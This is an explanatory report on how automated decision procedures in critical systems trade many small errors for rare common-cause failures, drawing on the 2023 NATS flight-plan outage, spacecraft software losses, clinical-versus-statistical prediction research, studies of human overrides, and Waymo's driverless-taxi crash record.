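# Rare unforeseen failures when automated procedures replace human judgement in critical systems

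## Automated decisions in critical systems: the terms and the argument

An automated decision procedure is a rule, program or trained model that chooses and carries out an action a person used to choose. Airlines, stock exchanges, grid operators and computing companies use these procedures in critical systems, meaning systems whose failure can kill people or stop a service that many others depend on. The procedures usually do the job at least as well as people did. Occasionally, a situation arises that nobody planned for, and a procedure causes far more harm than a single clerk's mistake could have.

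The decision whether to accept a flight plan can be automated to different degrees. An airline that wants to cross controlled airspace has to file a plan giving the aircraft type, speed and route, which a person or a program must check and send to the controllers along the way. In the simplest arrangement, a clerk reads the plan and types it in. NATS, the company that runs most of Britain's air traffic control, processed flight plans mostly by hand in the late 1990s. With an advisory tool, software compares the route with a database and flags whatever looks wrong, but the clerk still decides. NATS went further in 2004, when it let a program translate part of each plan and had staff fill in the rest. Under the replacement it introduced in 2018, staff normally handled only the few plans that the program had rejected.

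Acceptance now works in much the same way across Europe. Airlines send their flight plans to a central system at EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, and receive an automatic reply. "ACK" means the system has successfully processed the plan against the data it held at that moment. Fintraffic's *Preparation of a flight plan* (2026) explains to pilots in Finland that "MAN" means the plan has gone to manual processing. People still take part, but mainly when the system could not process a plan automatically.

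An automated procedure can look better than human judgement by average error rate but worse by expected loss. The average error rate is the share of ordinary decisions that turn out wrong, or the number of harmful events per unit of use, such as crashes per million miles. Expected loss is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability, so one enormous loss can dominate it even when that loss is very unlikely. A rare unforeseen failure can cause such a loss. It is harmful behaviour in a situation that seldom occurs and that the designers neither specified nor tested. The cause is usually a design omission, a situation, input or interaction that the designers left out, so that the procedure does the wrong thing while working as built.

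An invented example shows how far the average error rate and the expected loss can diverge. Suppose clerks make a million decisions a year, get one in a thousand wrong, and each mistake costs £100. The expected loss is £100,000 a year. A program that gets one in ten thousand wrong reduces this to £10,000. If the program also has a one-in-twenty chance each year of a failure costing £50 million, that adds £2.5 million a year. The average error rate has fallen to a tenth while the expected loss has grown about twenty-five-fold, and in nineteen years out of twenty nobody would notice. The owner may still gain on average if the program saves more than £2.41 million a year in wages.

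In the failures meant here, the input that breaks a system arrives by accident. Attacks are a separate subject because an attacker searches for that input, so its rarity in ordinary traffic offers no protection. Worn-out parts also differ, because they fail at random times and a spare usually keeps working. If two pumps each fail independently on one day in a thousand, both fail on the same day once in a million days. Two copies of a program that receive the same input do the same thing, so the second copy adds no protection. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several units fail at once because they share the same flaw, input or supplier.

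The argument also does not depend on AI pursuing goals of its own, which is the worry behind much of the writing on AI risk. A program that converts flight plans has no goals. The case is less clear for an AI agent, which is an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools and changing real systems. But an agent can also do damage simply because its instructions left something out.

### The argument in six steps

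1. Automation pays.
2. It usually lowers the average error rate too, so the record speaks for more of it.
3. Designers cannot list every situation that the procedure will meet.
4. With enough use, a situation they omitted occurs.
5. The same program runs in many places, so one omission can do harm in all of them together.
6. By then few people are able to step in.

If all six hold, an organisation that automates a critical decision exchanges many small errors for a few large ones. The argument alone does not settle whether this is a bad exchange, because that depends on the sizes and probabilities of the errors, as in the invented example.

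The claim that automation pays is empirical and the least disputed of the six. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) brought it into the literature on catastrophic AI risk in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*. They wrote about artificial general intelligence, AI that performs at or above the human level in a wide variety of domains, but they started with vending machines and programs that find legal documents. Employers automate, they wrote, for "cost, efficiency and quality". Once a machine does a task as well as a person, or almost as well, buying and maintaining it may cost less than a salary, and it often works faster, for longer and with fewer errors. An employer can therefore have good reason to switch before the machine is as good as the person. Sotala and Yampolskiy also anticipated the end of the argument, that people get fewer chances to intervene in time as machines become more autonomous.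 One of their examples was the role of rapid automated trading in the "flash crash" of 2010.

Whether automation lowers the average error rate depends on the task. The evidence comes from experiments that compare simple formulas with expert judgement and from the crash record of Waymo's driverless taxis.

The claim that designers cannot list every situation rests mostly on arithmetic. Thirty independent yes-or-no conditions allow more than a billion combinations, too many to test by hand. A trained model has the same problem, except that the missing combinations are absent from its training examples instead of from a written specification. Only experience can show that some of the omitted combinations are dangerous, and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the British air traffic failure of 2023 provide relevant evidence. The British system stopped because six features of a single flight plan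 coincided, and NATS concluded afterwards that no one can foresee and test every scenario. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the arithmetic supports it.

Probability implies that an omitted situation will eventually turn up if the system is used heavily and the chance per use is above zero. If one flight plan in ten million contains the combination that makes the software fail, a system that handles fifteen million plans has a 78% chance of receiving at least one such plan. The NATS software had processed roughly fifteen million plans since September 2018, and it caused no delays until August 2023. Such a record is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks, because by a standard rule of thumb in statistics, *n* trials without a failure rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above 3/*n*. Five years without a failure are therefore compatible with a system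 that fails every twenty months on average, and the rule assumes that conditions stay the same.

One has to check case by case how many places share a program and whether they fail together. For power grids, this report uses the blackouts of 2003 and 2025, in which much of the failure spread by cascade, a chain in which the failure of one part causes the next to fail. For AI agents working alongside older automation, it uses the running of large computer systems in 2025 and 2026. The same question applies to backups. According to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), the British standby system took over from the main one, processed the same plan in the same way, and stopped too. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds. Both machines had entered their safe state, which a system is designed to enter when it detects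 a fault. For a flight-plan processor, that means it stops processing flight plans.

The last step in the argument concerns human override, a person's power to stop or reverse an automated decision in time. This step is the most open to dispute. In automated trading in 2010 and 2012, the obstacle to override was speed. People did have time to choose during a missile alarm in 1983 and before a mid-air collision in 2002, but the two cases support opposite conclusions about the value of override. Staffing may be a more common obstacle. When the British software stopped, capacity fell from typically 800 flight plans an hour in a busy period to about 60. The Civil Aviation Authority attributed the drop to the number of terminals and trained staff, which was suited to the ordinary task of correcting a few rejected plans. Skills also fade with disuse, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed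 out in 1983. The people who remain may show automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it.

### Perrow and the high-reliability reply

Parts of this argument date back to *Normal Accidents* (1984), which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed from his study of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will have accidents however well people design and manage them. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways the operators cannot foresee or even see. Tight coupling means that parts depend on each other so closely and react so quickly that operators have no time to step in. A trivial fault can therefore set off events that nobody understands until they are over. Adding safety devices may not help, since each device is one more part that can interact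 with the rest. Where the possible catastrophe was big enough, Perrow was prepared to recommend radically redesigning the technology or giving it up.

The reply came from Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and their colleagues at Berkeley, who in the 1980s studied organisations that, by that argument, should have been having such accidents but mostly were not. They observed flight operations on aircraft carriers and work in air traffic and power-plant control rooms. Crews there trained constantly and checked each other's work, and in tense moments authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem, regardless of rank. On this view, good organisations can operate safely even though complexity and tight coupling make it hard.

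One can object that the high-reliability researchers chose organisations with good records, and that a good record is weak evidence about very rare events, just as fifteen million uneventful flight plans are. But if the researchers were right, their explanation is a problem for automation, because in nearly every part of it an experienced person with the authority to act catches the surprise. An organisation that replaces those people with a program cannot assume that its good record will continue.

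### Specification errors and coding errors

People usually attribute the failure of an automated system to a software bug. Strictly, a bug is a coding error, which means the program does not do what its specification requires. A specification error happens earlier, when the specification requires the wrong thing or omits a case that later arises. The program can then follow its specification and still fail. Testing a program against its specification can find coding errors, but not requirements missing from the specification.

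O'Reilly's *Safety requirements*, a passage from a software engineering textbook, gives the example of an Airbus accident at Warsaw airport. The inquiry found no errors in the braking program, which had followed its specification, but the specification had not accounted for a rare situation.

The probable cause of the Mars Polar Lander's loss in 1999 shows the mechanism in more detail. Each of the spacecraft's three legs carried a sensor to detect contact with the ground. On contact, the software had to cut the descent engines within 50 milliseconds, or the lander might tip over. The sensors also gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, high above the surface. Engineers knew about this signal, but the software requirements did not specifically describe it, so the designers made no provision for it. At 40 metres the program began to use the sensor data, apparently treated the earlier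 false signal as a landing, and shut down the engines, so the lander hit the ground at 22 metres per second.

*The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, by the MIT engineer Leveson, compares five losses of the late 1990s. She argues that in most software-related accidents the components met their specifications but their combined behaviour was disastrous. She adds that specifications tend to describe normal conditions well but rarely state what the software must not do. Some of her cases illustrate this less well than others. In one, a military satellite ended up in a useless orbit because an engineer had entered a wrong constant in a file, which was a plain mistake.

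Leveson's account of the Ariane 5 rocket, lost on its first flight in 1996, also explains why the habits of hardware engineering persist. The Ariane programme had planned for random hardware failures, and it is sensible to respond to those by shutting down the faulty computer and switching to the spare. But the main and spare computers received the same unexpected value, and both shut down as their designers intended. Leveson points out that software does not wear out, so every error in it is a design error, and a duplicate contains the same error.

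Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, examined 387 errors found in late testing of the Voyager and Galileo probes. She classed 87 of the Voyager errors and 122 of the Galileo errors as safety-related, and traced each from the fault in the program to the human error and then to the weakness in the process. In about half of the safety-related cases (52% for Voyager, 47% for Galileo), the software had the required function but performed it wrongly. The main cause was that developers had not recognised or understood the requirement, and in nearly half of the errors of that kind a requirement was missing altogether. Faults in the connection between the software and the rest of the spacecraft came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, seldom within one. Errors unrelated to safety more often came from the later design phase.

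Testers caught all of these before they could do harm, so the counts show what engineers get wrong and only indirectly what destroys spacecraft. A later paper, Lutz and Mikulski's *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, examines 189 critical anomalies on seven spacecraft after launch. Of these, 44 led to changes in the onboard software, including 15 that corrected code alone, 9 that corrected the design logic and 11 that added a new requirement. Seven of the 11 concerned rare events. In one, two redundant units both failed and a message queue overflowed; in another, drifting debris interfered with the craft's ability to work out its position. The old requirements had hardly ever been wrong, but they had not covered the case, and Lutz and Mikulski found it hard to see how better analysis before launch could readily have prevented this. "Bug" is still sometimes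 the right word, since corrections to code outnumbered new requirements.

Engineers on another interplanetary mission reached a similar result. In an account published by NASA (2013), they traced most of 130 root causes to a poor understanding of what a function or an interface had to do, rather than to coding errors.

Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* has the widest sample and the most subjective one. It classifies 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, nine-tenths of them in aerospace. In 40% of them, the program lacked code it needed. Ordinary programming mistakes account for ten incidents, or 18% (the paper's abstract gives 16%). In 85%, the software produced wrong output, which is harder to notice than no output. Prokop classified the incidents in hindsight, and other experts would classify some differently. For example, Prokop attributes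 the Ariane 5 failure to a programming mistake, while Leveson attributes it to errors of specification and design.

Her incident list also suggests that many omissions can be foreseen. Of the 22 incidents with absent code, her team judged that nine involved something a project could not reasonably have known in advance. By that judgement, a careful project could have found the omissions in the other 13. The team counted the 737 MAX among the nine, which is debatable.

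The British failure of 2023 had features of both a coding error and an unforeseen case. According to NATS, its requirements included logic that would have handled the flight plan that caused the failure, but the manufacturer inadvertently left it out of the code. The combination of conditions was so hard to predict that the formal test programme did not include it, and the omission remained in the system for almost five years. The software fault in the North American blackout of 2003 was also a coding error. It was a race condition, in which the result depends on the accidental order of two processes. Testers can miss such a fault, much as specification writers can miss a case, because the circumstances that would reveal it hardly ever arise.

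## Experiments comparing formulas with expert judgement

Evidence that fixed procedures make fewer errors than experts is older than the electronic computer. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 1,000 parole cases in Illinois. He took 21 facts about each man, such as his age, his offence and whether he had ever held a job, and counted how many were favourable. Two prison psychiatrists also judged the men and, unlike the count, could call a case doubtful. When predicting failure on parole, one psychiatrist was right 30% of the time and the other 51%. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a collection of extracts from the book that made such studies famous, puts the count at 69%. The psychiatrists did slightly better at predicting success, with 85% and 80% against 76%. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) gives different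 figures for the count, 86% for success and 51% for failure. In both versions, the count did about as well as the psychiatrists or better.

The psychologist Paul Meehl compared formulas with expert judgement in his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). By "clinical" he meant that an expert weighed the evidence in his or her head. Grove and Meehl later called this the informal method, and contrasted it with a formal method that uses an equation or a table to arrive at a probability. Meehl found 16 to 20 relevant studies, depending on how strict the selection was. In all but one, the formula was about as accurate as the clinician or more accurate. He was cautious about generalizing this result because nearly all the studies were about predicting reoffending, recovery from psychosis or success in training.

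In one of Meehl's studies, a clerk predicted the grades of 162 new students at the University of Minnesota by putting their school rank and an aptitude score into an equation. Counsellors, most of whom had doctorates, used the same two numbers plus further tests, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. The clerk's predictions correlated with the actual grades at 0.45 for men and 0.70 for women, compared with 0.35 and 0.69 for the counsellors' predictions. The difference was not statistically significant, but the clerk cost much less to employ.

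William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies in 2000. Mechanical procedures were substantially more accurate in 46% of the comparisons and experts in 6%, and the researchers counted the other 48% as ties. Recht notes that when the procedures won, they were more often far ahead. In 2006, Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues reviewed 48 predictions and found similar results, with the statistical method ahead in 52%, the clinicians ahead in 10% and the two about equal in 38%.

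The formulas that beat experts were often very crude. In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that one hardly needs to calculate how much weight to give each factor. He compared experts with formulas that weighted every factor equally, and with formulas whose weights were random except for whether each factor counted for or against. Both kinds generally did better than the experts. He attributed this to experts knowing which factors matter and in which direction, but being poor at combining them.

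In one of Meehl's studies, skilled readers of case files rated several factors for each client, and a rough index built from their ratings correlated at 0.52 with the progress of 47 new clients. When the same readers predicted progress directly from the interviews, their predictions were worthless and they disagreed with one another. *Psychological AI* describes a later rule for bail decisions whose weights were deliberately rounded, following Dawes's idea. The results also extend beyond human behaviour. Bishop and Trout report in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment* that a formula predicted 83% of the variance in auction prices of mature red Bordeaux, more than expert tasters did.

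Bail is harder to study, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues addressed this by using the differences in how many defendants New York judges release. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released and had an algorithm select which of them to jail next. In their simulations, the algorithm could either reduce failures to appear in court by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in such failures.

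In some comparisons, formulas are no more accurate than people. According to *Psychological AI*, COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses more than 130 variables, predicts reoffending no better than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated the best-known experiment of this kind and also found that people and the algorithm did equally well. But algorithms did better in the three other datasets it examined, especially when participants did not learn immediately whether they had been right. That condition is closer to the situation of a judge, who may not find out for months, if at all.

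### AI models against professionals

Large AI models have extended the comparison to tasks that simple formulas cannot do. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft tested AI and doctors on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case began with a short description, and the doctor or the AI had to ask for each further finding or test. Microsoft's system, running on OpenAI's o3 model, diagnosed 80% of cases correctly, while practising generalist physicians averaged 20%. However, the physicians could not use search engines or other references, and the journal selects such cases because they are unusual, so the gap is probably much smaller for a clinic's ordinary patients.

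OpenAI's GDPval test, also from 2025, covered 44 occupations. Professionals wrote and completed tasks from their own work, models did the same tasks, and other professionals compared the results without knowing who or what had produced them. The best model in the first round, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, equalled or beat the professional in just under 48% of comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI reported a figure of about 71% for its own GPT-5.2, and models have improved a great deal since. However, this kind of score counts a clumsy slide and dangerous advice equally, as one loss each.

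### Why formulas win on average

Recht argues that once everyone agrees to judge predictions by their average, statistical rules win almost by definition. Suppose someone has to predict whether each of many people will reoffend, with *y* = 1 if they do and *y* = 0 if they do not. The only information is a set of recorded facts, *x*. People with the same *x* look identical to the procedure, so they all receive the same prediction *p*. Let *q* be the share of them who do reoffend, and let *S*(*p*, *y*) be the penalty for predicting *p* when the outcome is *y*. The average penalty for this group is

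*q* · *S*(*p*, 1) + (1 − *q*) · *S*(*p*, 0).

The best prediction *p* therefore depends only on the group's rate *q* and on the chosen penalty. If the penalty is the squared error, its expected value is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* = *q*. A good table of past cases provides an estimate of *q*.

The proof assumes that the future will resemble the past. Recht points out that statistical rules lose accuracy as populations change. Technology companies constantly retrain their systems for this reason, while a medical risk score may stay the same for decades. Recht also limits the result to questions that have a few possible answers and machine-readable data.

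Another limit matters more for critical systems. The experiments scored cases one at a time, usually over a fairly short and stable period. This design measures the average error rate well, but it has almost no chance of detecting a failure that happens once in a century and affects every case at once.

### The broken leg

Meehl himself raised the best-known objection to relying on a formula. In his example, a table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday an observer knows that Glotz has just broken his leg. The table doesn't account for broken legs, so the observer is obviously right to overrule it.

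Meehl accepted this, but he asked how often observers are right when they claim to have seen a broken leg. If the professor goes to the cinema on 90 of 100 Fridays, a formula that always predicts he will go is right 90 times. If a broken leg explains one of his ten absences, an observer who overrules the formula only on that Friday is right 91 times. But if the observer also overrules it on nine other Fridays that seem special but are really no different from the rest, about eight of those nine overrides will be wrong, and the total falls to about 84, below the formula's 90.

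How sure an observer must be that a formula is wrong before overriding it depends on the harm each mistake would do. Let *N* be the harm from a needless override and *M* the harm from following the formula when it is wrong. Overriding is justified if the chance that the formula is wrong exceeds *N*/(*N* + *M*). If the two harms are equal, the chance must be more than half. If following a wrong formula does 99 times as much harm as a needless override, any chance above 1% is enough, so a person may be right to override even when nearly all their overrides prove needless. In medicine, *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) similarly concludes that the preferred method for a given condition depends on the relative benefits and harms of true and false positive diagnoses.

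### What happens when people may overrule a formula

In one of Meehl's early studies, fourteen counsellors predicted the grades of 543 new students, and eleven were less accurate than a two-variable equation. Counsellors who saw the equation's prediction before making their own still tended to do worse than the equation, though the result was only marginally statistically significant. Seeing the prediction did help the weaker counsellors, who then predicted as well as the good ones.

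*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) is the largest study of overrides in hiring. Fifteen firms introduced an online test that rated applicants for low-skilled service jobs green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could still hire whomever they liked. Staff turnover was a serious problem for these firms. The median worker left after 99 days, sometimes having spent nearly a month or more of that time in paid training. Hoffman and colleagues compared places that had introduced the test with places that had not yet done so, and found that the test made people stay about a quarter longer.

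They then counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a green or yellow one. On average, managers made 22% of the possible exceptions. A manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed for about 6% less time. If managers had made exceptions because interviews revealed something the test had missed, those who made the most should have had the best results.

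To check whether these managers simply had weaker green applicants to choose from, Hoffman and colleagues looked at people whom a manager had passed over and hired in a later month. Greens passed over in favour of a red stayed roughly 14% longer than the red did, and yellows roughly 12% longer. For greens passed over in favour of a yellow, the difference was only 4% and not statistically clear. At the firms that measured output per hour, workers hired as exceptions did not seem to work faster. The study had no data on job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been hires made after a green turned the job down. It was also not a randomised experiment, and the jobs were simple. The paper cites research in which human discretion proved useful in more skilled work, such as judging scientific proposals.

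Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The judges received an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain each defendant and often overrode it. Strict judges see less misconduct because they release fewer defendants, so the study compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. The judges' overrides raised misconduct before trial by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of judges did worse than it would have, and nearly 70% did worse than if they had chosen at random.

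But one judge in ten beat the algorithm. These judges overruled it about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they seem to have made better use of information that was not on paper. In a survey, they attached more importance to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges attached more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also put too much weight on things that predict little, such as an address in another state. After a case in which another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges became more likely to detain low-risk people, apparently seeing reasons for an exception where there were none.

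The opposite mistake is automation bias, which becomes important when operators have only minutes to act. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. A lenient recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, possibly because judges who follow the algorithm take less of the blame if things go wrong. However, *Man and Machine Artificial Intelligence and Judicial Decision Making* (2026), a review of the field, finds that such tools have had a modest effect or none on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Both findings can be true if judges ignore the tools in most cases but rely on them in close ones.

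For an organisation that wants a low average error rate, the evidence favours restricting overrides, or allowing them only to people who have shown that they are good at it. It does not favour removing the stop switch from a critical system, because the hiring managers and judges overruled the formula routinely, and neither kind of mistake they could make was hundreds of times worse than the other. An operator of a critical system may lose the whole service by failing to stop a program, whereas stopping it for an hour may cause some delay.

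### What an average can hide

Suppose an organisation has 1,000 sites, each making 10,000 decisions a year. People err in one decision in 1,000 on average, independently of one another, and each error causes a loss of 1 unit. The expected loss across all ten million decisions is therefore 10,000 units a year. Because the errors are independent, the annual loss varies little. Its standard deviation is about 100 units, so a loss of 10,500 or more would be extremely unlikely.

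Now the organisation replaces the people with one program at all the sites. The program makes one error in every 10,000 decisions, and these errors cause a loss of 1,000 a year. It also has a 1% chance each year of failing at every site at once, with a loss of *L*. The expected annual loss is 1,000 + 0.01*L*, which is lower than the 10,000 lost with people only if *L* is below 900,000.

If each wrong decision still did 1 unit of damage, the program would have to get every decision at every site wrong for 33 days to reach the limit of 900,000. But errors that happen together usually do more damage than the same errors spread over a year, because no neighbouring site can take over the work. A one-day failure affects about 27,000 decisions, so it would reach the limit if each did 33 units of damage, which is easy to imagine at a hospital or an air traffic centre.

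The organisation does not know that the yearly chance of a joint failure is 1%, and if it guesses wrong, it will not quickly find out from experience. At that rate, the probability of ten years without a joint failure is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. The table shows how little the organisation would learn from those ten years.

| True yearly chance of a joint failure | Probability of ten clean years | Cost of a joint failure above which people are cheaper |
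|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 9,000,000 |
| 1% | 90% | 900,000 |
| 5% | 60% | 180,000 |
| 10% | 35% | 90,000 |

A manager who has seen ten years without a failure could be in any of the four rows. Even the yearly chance of failure in the last row would produce such a record about one time in three, although the acceptable cost in that row is a hundredth of the cost in the first. By the rule of thumb for trials without a failure, it would take about 300 failure-free years to rule out a yearly chance above 1%, and nobody runs the same program unchanged for that long. Meehl ended his book by saying that the actuary will have the final word, but for these failures the actuary has no table of past cases to estimate from.

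Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, offer a way to divide up the expected loss of a single decision:

expected loss = *P*(*F*) × *P*(*H* | *F*, *A*) × *E*[*S* | *H*].

*P*(*F*) is the probability that the system fails. *P*(*H* | *F*, *A*) is the probability that a failure leads to harm, given the level of automation *A*, and *E*[*S* | *H*] is the average size of the harm. The paper's invented example is a lender with 1,000 applications a month, a failure in 3% of them and an average harm of $50,000. With almost no human review, 85% of the failures lead to harm, and the expected loss is 0.03 × 0.85 × $50,000 = $1,275 per application, or $1,275,000 a month. If reviewers catch 85% of the failures, the expected loss falls to $225,000 a month. Reviewers who cost $100,000 a month would therefore save more than ten times their cost.

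The middle factor is useful because engineers test how often a system is wrong but can forget to ask how often anyone would stop it. However, the formula has no separate term for a joint failure. In the example with 1,000 sites, if a joint failure causes a loss of exactly 900,000, people and program both have an expected loss of 0.001 per decision. That figure is correct for both, but it doesn't show how they differ in their risk of joint failure. Srivastava and Sah also assume that the level of automation does not change the probability of failure, although they admit that this may not hold. When they apply the formula to Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 2012, they treat that one loss as the expected loss and derive a 98% chance of failure per software deployment, which cannot be reliably estimated from a single disaster.

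### Whether to minimise expected loss

Robohub's *To err is algorithm* (2017), an essay on the economics of automated decisions, gives a simple rule for when to automate. A decision is worth automating when *a*/(1 − *a*) > *p*/*r*, where *a* is the program's accuracy, *p* is the penalty for a wrong decision and *r* is the reward for a correct one. A program that is right 9,999 times in 10,000 passes this test if the penalty is less than 9,999 times the reward.

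The main argument for minimising expected loss is that it leads to the smallest total loss over many separate risks, provided each is small enough to bear. An organisation that always avoids the worst case will lose more in the long run, and in a hospital or on the roads those losses will include lives. Strict worst-case rules also ignore probability. The economist John Harsanyi made this objection in 1975 with the example of someone in New York choosing between a bad job there and a much better one in Chicago. Taking the better job requires a flight, which might crash, so a person who considers only the worst outcome has to stay in New York. Under the same rule, an organisation would have to reject the shared program even if the chance of a joint failure were one in a billion.

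A lower average loss over the long run doesn't help an organisation that fails before then. Suppose a joint failure costs 500,000. The program's expected loss is then 6,000 a year, clearly lower than the 10,000 expected with people. But if the organisation has reserves of 300,000, a single joint failure would ruin it, and the chance of at least one over 30 years is 26%. Insurance can help if the organisation's failure is unrelated to those of the insurer's other customers, but an insurer whose customers all run the same program would have to pay all of them in the same week.

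Another reason for caution is that calculating expected loss requires a probability, which for joint failures is usually a guess that could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. An owner who prefers the program has a motive to guess low. The loss often falls on passengers or patients who had no part in the decision and received little of the saving.

As a middle course, an organisation can minimise expected loss while refusing any option whose chance of ruin exceeds a set limit, or it can give extra weight to the average loss in the worst 1% of years. In the example, that average is about 501,000 for the program and a little over 10,000 for the people. Someone has to choose the limit or the weight, because it cannot be derived from the statistics. Expected loss seems the right guide for losses that an organisation can absorb and repair, provided that it includes the joint failures, but there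 is a strong case for giving extra weight to losses that would end the organisation or kill many people.

The choice of rule affects how many people and programs an organisation keeps. Robohub recommends keeping human supervisors even where errors cost little, because they provide a buffer if accuracy suddenly drops and can raise the alarm. But the essay's formula justifies paying for supervision only if (*r* + *p*)(1 − *a*)*k* exceeds the cost of supervision, where *k* is the share of decisions that people check. This value approaches zero as accuracy approaches 100%, so a manager who applies the formula to ordinary years will dismiss the supervisors when the program looks most reliable.

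The same goes for buying a second program. If two programs each ran half the sites, each with its own 1% annual chance of a failure costing 250,000, the expected loss would stay at 6,000. But a single failure would no longer exhaust the reserves of 300,000, and both programs would fail in the same year only once in 10,000 years. This holds only if the programs don't share a design omission, and they may well share one if both teams worked from the same specification.

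## Waymo's driverless taxis

Waymo, part of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas. It opened the service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and other cities. A program steers, brakes and decides when to give way. In an unusual situation, it can send a query to a remote employee, who supplies information while the program keeps control of the car.

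Waymo's driverless taxis have a very low average error rate. It is documented better than that of most automated decision procedures, because federal rules require Waymo to report its crashes and the company chooses to publish its mileage. But the taxis have also failed repeatedly in ways that a crash rate does not measure, and each time every car in the fleet had the same flaw.

### The crash record

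Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The table compares its crashes per million miles with its estimate for human drivers in the same places. Waymo shows its confidence intervals only as error bars on charts, so the intervals below come from applying its method, an exact Poisson calculation, to the crash counts that its figures imply (about 3, 80 and 183).

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles (95% interval) | Human benchmark | Reduction |
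|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 (0.002–0.032) | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 (0.23–0.37) | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 (0.58–0.78) | 3.77 | 82% |

The first interval is wide because it is based on three crashes, but its upper end is still less than a sixth of the human rate.

Waymo builds the benchmark from police-recorded crashes and passenger-vehicle mileage in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It then gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, since crashes are generally more frequent in dense areas. The human rate for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix. Finally, Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that, by a federal estimate, go unreported to police.

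That last adjustment is open to challenge because it relies on a national estimate, and reporting habits vary by place. Without it, the benchmark for injury crashes would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82% to 74%. The benchmark for serious injuries doesn't include this adjustment.

Critics can also object that the average human driver is a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. Waymo replies that nobody can calculate the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they cover. In a study of insurance claims by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, the taxis had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving the newest cars. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the gap, though the study could not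 separate out the drunk drivers.

Another possible bias is that a driverless taxi has one fewer person to injure, and nobody inside between trips. This probably lowers Waymo's injury figures a little. The airbag figures show the same reduction, which this bias cannot explain because airbags open whether or not anyone is sitting behind them.

Waymo had raised the human crash figures to include unreported crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, instead removed the driverless crashes that a person would not have reported. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable driver would have called the police. They counted a crash if an airbag opened, for example, but not if someone complained of pain and left the scene. They kept only 22% of the 736 crashes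 they examined, which involved Waymo and other companies.

After exclusions, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles (95% interval roughly 1.0 to 1.6). Human drivers in the same areas and years had about four police-reported crashes per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. The taxis rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often, which makes sense because a car has less control over what happens behind it.

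The institute's method probably understates the difference, because many people fail to report reportable crashes, while the researchers counted every reportable Waymo crash. However, the result depends on the researchers' judgement of short written descriptions and on mileage data that only Waymo can supply. Teoh and colleagues concluded that coding descriptions by hand will not be feasible as fleets grow.

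The results also varied widely between cities. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, based on very little data. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is a 90% reduction in injury crashes. The two studies count different crashes over different years, and Waymo gives extra weight to busy districts, which raises the human rate. Even so, the gap is large enough that any single percentage should be treated with caution. Both studies are still strong evidence that the taxis crash less often than the average driver on city streets.

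Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where the company says it has driven too few miles to compare. It also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, such as a collision between two cars swerving round a stalled taxi, because police records likewise do not count a human driver whose car was not touched. Dangerous or disruptive behaviour that did not end in a crash is not included either.

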